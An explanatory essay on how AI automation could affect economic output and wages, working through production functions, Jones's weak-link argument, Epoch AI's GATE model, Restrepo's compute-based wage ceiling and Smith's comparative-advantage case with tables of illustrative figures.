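If AI could do every job, a country could add workers by buying chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey in which one in five US workers said AI already does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Economists have modelled what would happen to output and wages if AI replaced much more labour. Their results differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about the work that is hardest to automate.

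### What extra labour does to output

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. The most common one combines capital $K$, such as machines and buildings, with labour $L$:

$$Y = A K^{0.4} L^{0.6}$$

$Y$ is output, and $A$ measures how efficiently the economy uses its inputs. The exponents correspond to shares of income, so this economy pays 60% of its income to workers. Doubling effective labour multiplies output by $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5. Output less than doubles because twice as many workers share the same machines and buildings. If capital doubles too, output doubles, but building a factory takes much longer than starting another copy of an AI model.

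This formula lets firms use labour in place of capital fairly easily. If capital is harder to replace, extra labour adds less. With $K$ and $L$ measured relative to today's levels, one such formula is:

$$Y = \frac{A}{0.4/K + 0.6/L}$$

Economists would say that the elasticity of substitution is one half. If labour became 10% cheaper relative to capital, firms would use only about 5% more labour for each unit of capital, compared with about 10% more under the first formula. The difference matters little for a doubling of labour but a great deal for larger increases:

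| Effective labour, with capital fixed | Output if capital is easier to replace | Output if capital is harder to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 4.0× | 2.2× |
| 100× | 15.8× | 2.5× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.5× |

The estimate from memory supply is that chips shipped through 2027 could supply the hours of up to 720 million full-time workers. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper on Epoch AI's economic model of automation, puts the world's labour force at 3.6 billion. Adding 720 million workers would increase it by 20% and raise output by about 12% under the first formula. With a model that needs fewer chips per worker, the same chips could supply 8 billion workers, which would double output. Both results assume that AI workers can do every job as well as the average person, which no current model can.

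### Tasks that hold back the rest

A company that gets its software for nothing still has to decide what to build and persuade people to buy it. Some economists call such tasks weak links, because a shortage of any one of them limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix. A computer does this very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

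GATE's default values illustrate the strength of the effect. The labour exponent is 0.65, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction $f$ of all tasks, while capital stays fixed. If people can't move out of the tasks AI takes over, output grows by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. If they all move to the remaining tasks, it grows by a factor of $1/(1-f)^{1.65}$.

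| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Output if people can't move | Output if people move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02× | 1.03× |
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 2× | 3.1× |
| 90% | 10× | 45× |
| 99% | 100× | 2,000× |

Unlimited labour for the first half of all tasks roughly triples output at most. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by another 45. This is why Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. (The GATE paper gives a larger gain in its own illustration, saying that unlimited labour on a third of tasks would multiply output by 2.25 if the elasticity were two thirds. That is the increase in the combined labour input. With capital fixed, output would rise about 1.7-fold.)

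In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that capital's productivity on individual tasks in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In a January talk, they said one key assumption behind the method is that the tasks firms newly automate are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

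With a 3-point gap, automation raises growth only modestly unless it is very broad. If machines take over tasks that make up 10% of all costs, and the gap stays at 3 points, yearly growth rises by about 0.3 points. To raise growth by a full point, machines would have to take over tasks that make up a third of all costs. The contribution also shrinks over time, because automated tasks become cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending.

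*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti's paper, reports that their figures include output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable only after 2100. Over 14 years, 4% is less than 0.3 points a year. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites this figure but forecasts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Jones still calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and accepts that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

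The clearest evidence against the weak-link view would be rapid growth while people still did much of the work, such as growth of 10% a year with people doing half of all tasks. Tasks would then have to be much easier to substitute for one another than Jones thinks. Spending on AI offers a weaker test. For a fixed set of tasks, the theory predicts that this spending falls as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the AI boom had doubled investment in US computing infrastructure to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026, although the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year. But people were also using AI for new tasks, and much of the investment is for tasks that investors expect AI to do later, so the increase doesn't refute the theory.

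Official statistics could also miss an acceleration in growth. Epoch AI estimates that they have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028, which is more than many economists expect AI to add to growth.

### GATE

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) also includes weak links, but it produces far faster growth. In the model, investment funds chips and research, the chips automate tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output funds more chips.

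The central quantity is effective compute, which is the number of operations that the world's chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. At every moment, the model divides effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference, which runs "digital workers" on those tasks. For each task:

$$\text{digital workers} = \frac{\text{inference compute given to the task}}{\text{compute that one worker needs}}$$

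Harder tasks need more compute per worker, so the same chips might supply a thousand workers for a simple task and ten for a hard one. If the AI system is too small for a task, extra inference can make up for some of the missing training. In the paper's example, the largest training run used $10^{30}$ operations and inference can rise to at most 100 times the usual amount, which is enough to do tasks that would normally call for a training run ten times as large. A task at this limit needs 100 times as much inference as it would with a large enough system. The smaller system cannot do tasks beyond the limit, however many chips run it.

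In Epoch AI's model, once training compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks to those AI can do. If full automation took five tenfold increases beyond the threshold, each would automate a fifth of the tasks that remained at the start. Epoch AI also assumes that AI can eventually do every task, that faster expansion makes chips disproportionately expensive, and that the stock of chips loses about 30% of its value a year.

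An imaginary planner decides how much to invest and how to divide the compute to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each task will require. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) ran the model with its default settings and again with three obstacles: research that paid off less for investors, doubt about whether AI would ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who couldn't change tasks.

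| Settings | Share of tasks that AI can do | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | More than 20% |
| Default | 50–70% | More than 30% |
| All three obstacles | 40% | 12% |
| All three obstacles | Around 100% | More than 30% |

For comparison, the world economy has grown about 3% a year in recent history. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, reports that even under conservative assumptions, the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

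These results are consistent with the weak-link arithmetic. With unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks, output can rise 1.8-fold, or about 2.5-fold if capital keeps pace. Growth of 20% a year would reach even the higher limit in about five years. Growth continues in GATE because AI keeps automating tasks beyond the initial 30%, whereas Jones and Tonetti expect the hardest tasks to take much longer to automate. They therefore differ mainly on how quickly more compute can automate the last tasks, and GATE's answer is an assumption rather than a result derived from evidence.

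The default run also badly overpredicts investment. Its planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Adding low returns to research and doubts about automation lowers the share only to about 15%. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, less than 1% of world output. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, because full automation could replace work that earns people about $50 trillion a year. A simpler explanation is that investors doubt the assumption that enough compute will automate everything, or doubt that they would keep the profits.

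GATE omits technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow, and the need for robots and scarce training data, which makes growth too fast. It also adds up digital workers without accounting for the limits to parallel work that Trammell describes. Because it has no prices, it can't show what happens to wages.

The model's default run predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. A different outcome wouldn't discredit the whole model, because Epoch AI presents its results as conditional forecasts. It would be much stronger evidence against the model if growth stayed near 3% for years after AI became able to do 30 or 40% of tasks and there were enough chips to do them at scale. The same is true if extra compute stopped enabling AI to do new tasks well before it could do all of them.

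### Wages when compute can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to pay in an economy where AI can do all work without human help. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that replacing a person at any task takes a finite, though perhaps very large, amount of it. This includes physical tasks, because computers can control machines.

The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is:

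$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

For a given task, $L$ is the number of people doing it, $Q$ is the compute assigned to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace one person. If only people can do the task, $\alpha$ is infinite.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within bounds. Crafts, hospitality and literature might be supplementary.

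As compute grows, AI eventually does every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it alongside AI. Suppose instead that AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest. The output of AI's half would keep growing with compute, while the size of the population would limit the output of the human half. Moving some compute to the human half would then raise total output more than adding to the already huge supply from AI's half. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

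If all work is essential, total output in the long run becomes:

$$Y = A \times (\text{compute} + \text{compute needed to replace the workforce})$$

Output is now the sum of what people and chips produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers, each of whom would take 10 units to replace. The workers are equivalent to another 1,000 units, so they earn half of all income. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises 50-fold and each worker earns the same as before, but workers' share of income falls to 1%. Output would then fall by only 1% if everyone stopped working, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

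The real economy is far short of that point, though it may not be many years away. Restrepo treats a worker as equivalent to the computation a brain performs, which he puts at $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second. At the lower figure, replacing 3.6 billion workers would take about 90 times the peak computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in about five years, or in 12 years at the higher figure. But chips rarely run at their peak, growth in the stock will probably slow, and the chips could replace workers only if AI were able to do their work.

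Workers as a group needn't lose from the change. Restrepo imagines a small group moving to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly as people did before and earn the old wage. If wages outside were lower, moving people into the zone would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently. So total wages must be at least as high as before. Wages in some occupations could still fall, and the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy.

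#### From the price of an agent-hour to a wage ceiling

In Restrepo's economy, nobody pays a person more for a piece of work than the compute to do it would cost. The price of an agent-hour therefore sets a ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling on hourly pay} = \frac{\text{price of an agent-hour}}{\text{speed} \times \text{success rate}}$$

An agent that works four times as fast as a person and succeeds half the time needs half an agent-hour to complete an hour's worth of human work. Li and Bye's revenue estimate implied a price of about $50 per agent-hour for a leading model, which gives a wage ceiling of $25 an hour, or $50,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The hardware cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on fully loaded GB300 chips was only 19 cents per agent-hour, which lowers the ceiling to about 10 cents an hour.

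Human checking raises the ceiling on wages because the employer must also pay the checker. Suppose each finished hour of work needs 12 minutes of checking by someone who earns the same wage. The employer is indifferent between the person and the agent when the wage $w$ equals $\$25 + 0.2w$, so the ceiling is $31.25. If checking took 54 minutes, the ceiling would be $250, and if it took an hour, there would be no ceiling. Better automatic checking could therefore lower wages more than a fall in chip prices would.

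Existing wages are well above such ceilings for some tasks. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do a software task for $1 to $10 when an engineer would take an hour and be paid $50 to $100. Engineers didn't have to accept $10 an hour, because they could spend their time on things GPT-5 couldn't do. In Restrepo's model, too, a worker's pay ends up depending on whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to replace. The ceiling applies to the whole job only once AI can do that task as well.

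How suddenly automation changes pay depends on whether compute or algorithms hold it back. If AI can do the work but chips are scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need little compute, and workers gradually move to the others, so pay changes smoothly. If chips are plentiful but better algorithms are needed, firms automate each task as soon as somebody invents a method for it. Pay can then drop suddenly when AI learns the last task in an occupation. The evidence from 2026 fits a mixture of the two, since customers of the largest models were short of chips and there were still many tasks that no model could do.

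Restrepo's model describes a distant limit, so today's slow growth doesn't count against it. It would count against the model if agents could do all the tasks in an occupation without supervision and customers were free to choose them, yet people in that occupation still earned several times the cost of the compute for many years. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the value of human company. That assumption would be wrong if patients kept paying far more for a human therapist however good the AI became.

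### Comparative advantage

In the economics newsletter article *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, the idea that whoever gives up the least by doing a job should do it. An investor who types fast still hires a slower typist, because the investor's time is worth more spent on deals. Compute is also limited, so giving a job to a person frees compute for more valuable work.

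His main example compares medicine with electrical engineering. The value of a person's engineering in this table is an addition, to complete the comparison:

| Value produced in an hour | Medical appointments | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| One person | $200 | $50 |

In this example, an hour of AI labour produces $2,000 of engineering or $1,000 of medicine, while an hour of a person's labour produces $50 or $200. AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up $2 of engineering for each dollar of medicine it provides, and the person gives up only 25 cents. With AI as the engineer and the person as the doctor, they produce $2,200 an hour together, compared with $1,050 if they swap roles. The person therefore stays a doctor and can earn up to $200 an hour, even though AI is five times as productive in medicine.

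Smith reposted the essay in 2026 and stressed that he had argued only that this outcome was possible, provided something limits AI but not people. He thinks chip production might be such a limit. By Rock's Law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be driving up the cost.

#### When compute becomes plentiful

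The example holds the value of engineering at $2,000 an hour however much compute there is. As the supply grows, AI finishes the most valuable engineering projects and moves on to less valuable ones. Once an extra unit of compute earns less than $1,000 an hour in engineering, its owner does better by offering medical appointments. From then on, doctors compete with AI directly. A doctor provides a fifth as much value as a unit of compute, so the doctor earns a fifth of its price:

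| Price of a unit of compute per hour | Who sees patients | A human doctor's pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | People | $200 |
| $1,000 | People and AI | $200 |
| $500 | People and AI | $100 |
| $100 | People and AI | $20 |

In the last row, people still have a comparative advantage in medicine, and a doctor can find work, but at a tenth of the old pay. Medical care also costs a tenth as much, so $20 buys as many appointments as $200 used to, but it buys less housing than $200 did unless rents have fallen as far. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about the level of wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough.

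Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of everything, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising "without limit". Restrepo's model supports only part of this claim. As compute grows, its price in terms of goods falls towards a fixed level above zero, and wages also settle at a fixed level.

Wages can grow again if AI also does scientific research. Each unit of compute then produces more every year, and so does each worker. If compute grows 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate ($\beta = 2$ in Restrepo's notation), his equations give wage growth of 10% a year and output growth of 30%. Workers become much richer while their share of income shrinks towards zero. The calculation assumes that twice the compute does twice the research, which may be too optimistic if researchers can't divide the work among so many agents.

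The wage ceiling also depends on how much compute the work takes, since it is that amount multiplied by the price of compute. Rents for some chips roughly doubled in 2026, as Smith would expect if compute were scarce. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better models and software cut the compute needed for a fixed task to about a third in a year. If both trends hold for the same task, the ceiling falls by about a third despite the doubling in rents. Scarce chips therefore protect workers' wages only while the price of compute rises faster than the compute needed per task falls.

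Smith worries more about inputs that people and AI both need. Horses remained good at pulling things after the car arrived, but their stables took up city land that had become more valuable for other uses, and their numbers collapsed. AI could similarly bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford it, so he favours limiting how much energy and land data centres can use. AI's demand for memory has already made phones and game consoles more expensive.

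He also summarises a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which human wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero, when AI takes over the last task that only people could do. If even a few tasks remain that AI cannot do, wages rise without limit instead. The people who do those scarce tasks become rich, which is an extreme form of Jones's weak links.

Smith's argument would be much weaker if pay fell sharply in an occupation soon after agents learned to do all of its work, while chips were still scarce and rents high. If rising energy and land prices left most people poorer, that would confirm his warning but also show that a shortage of compute isn't enough to protect human jobs.
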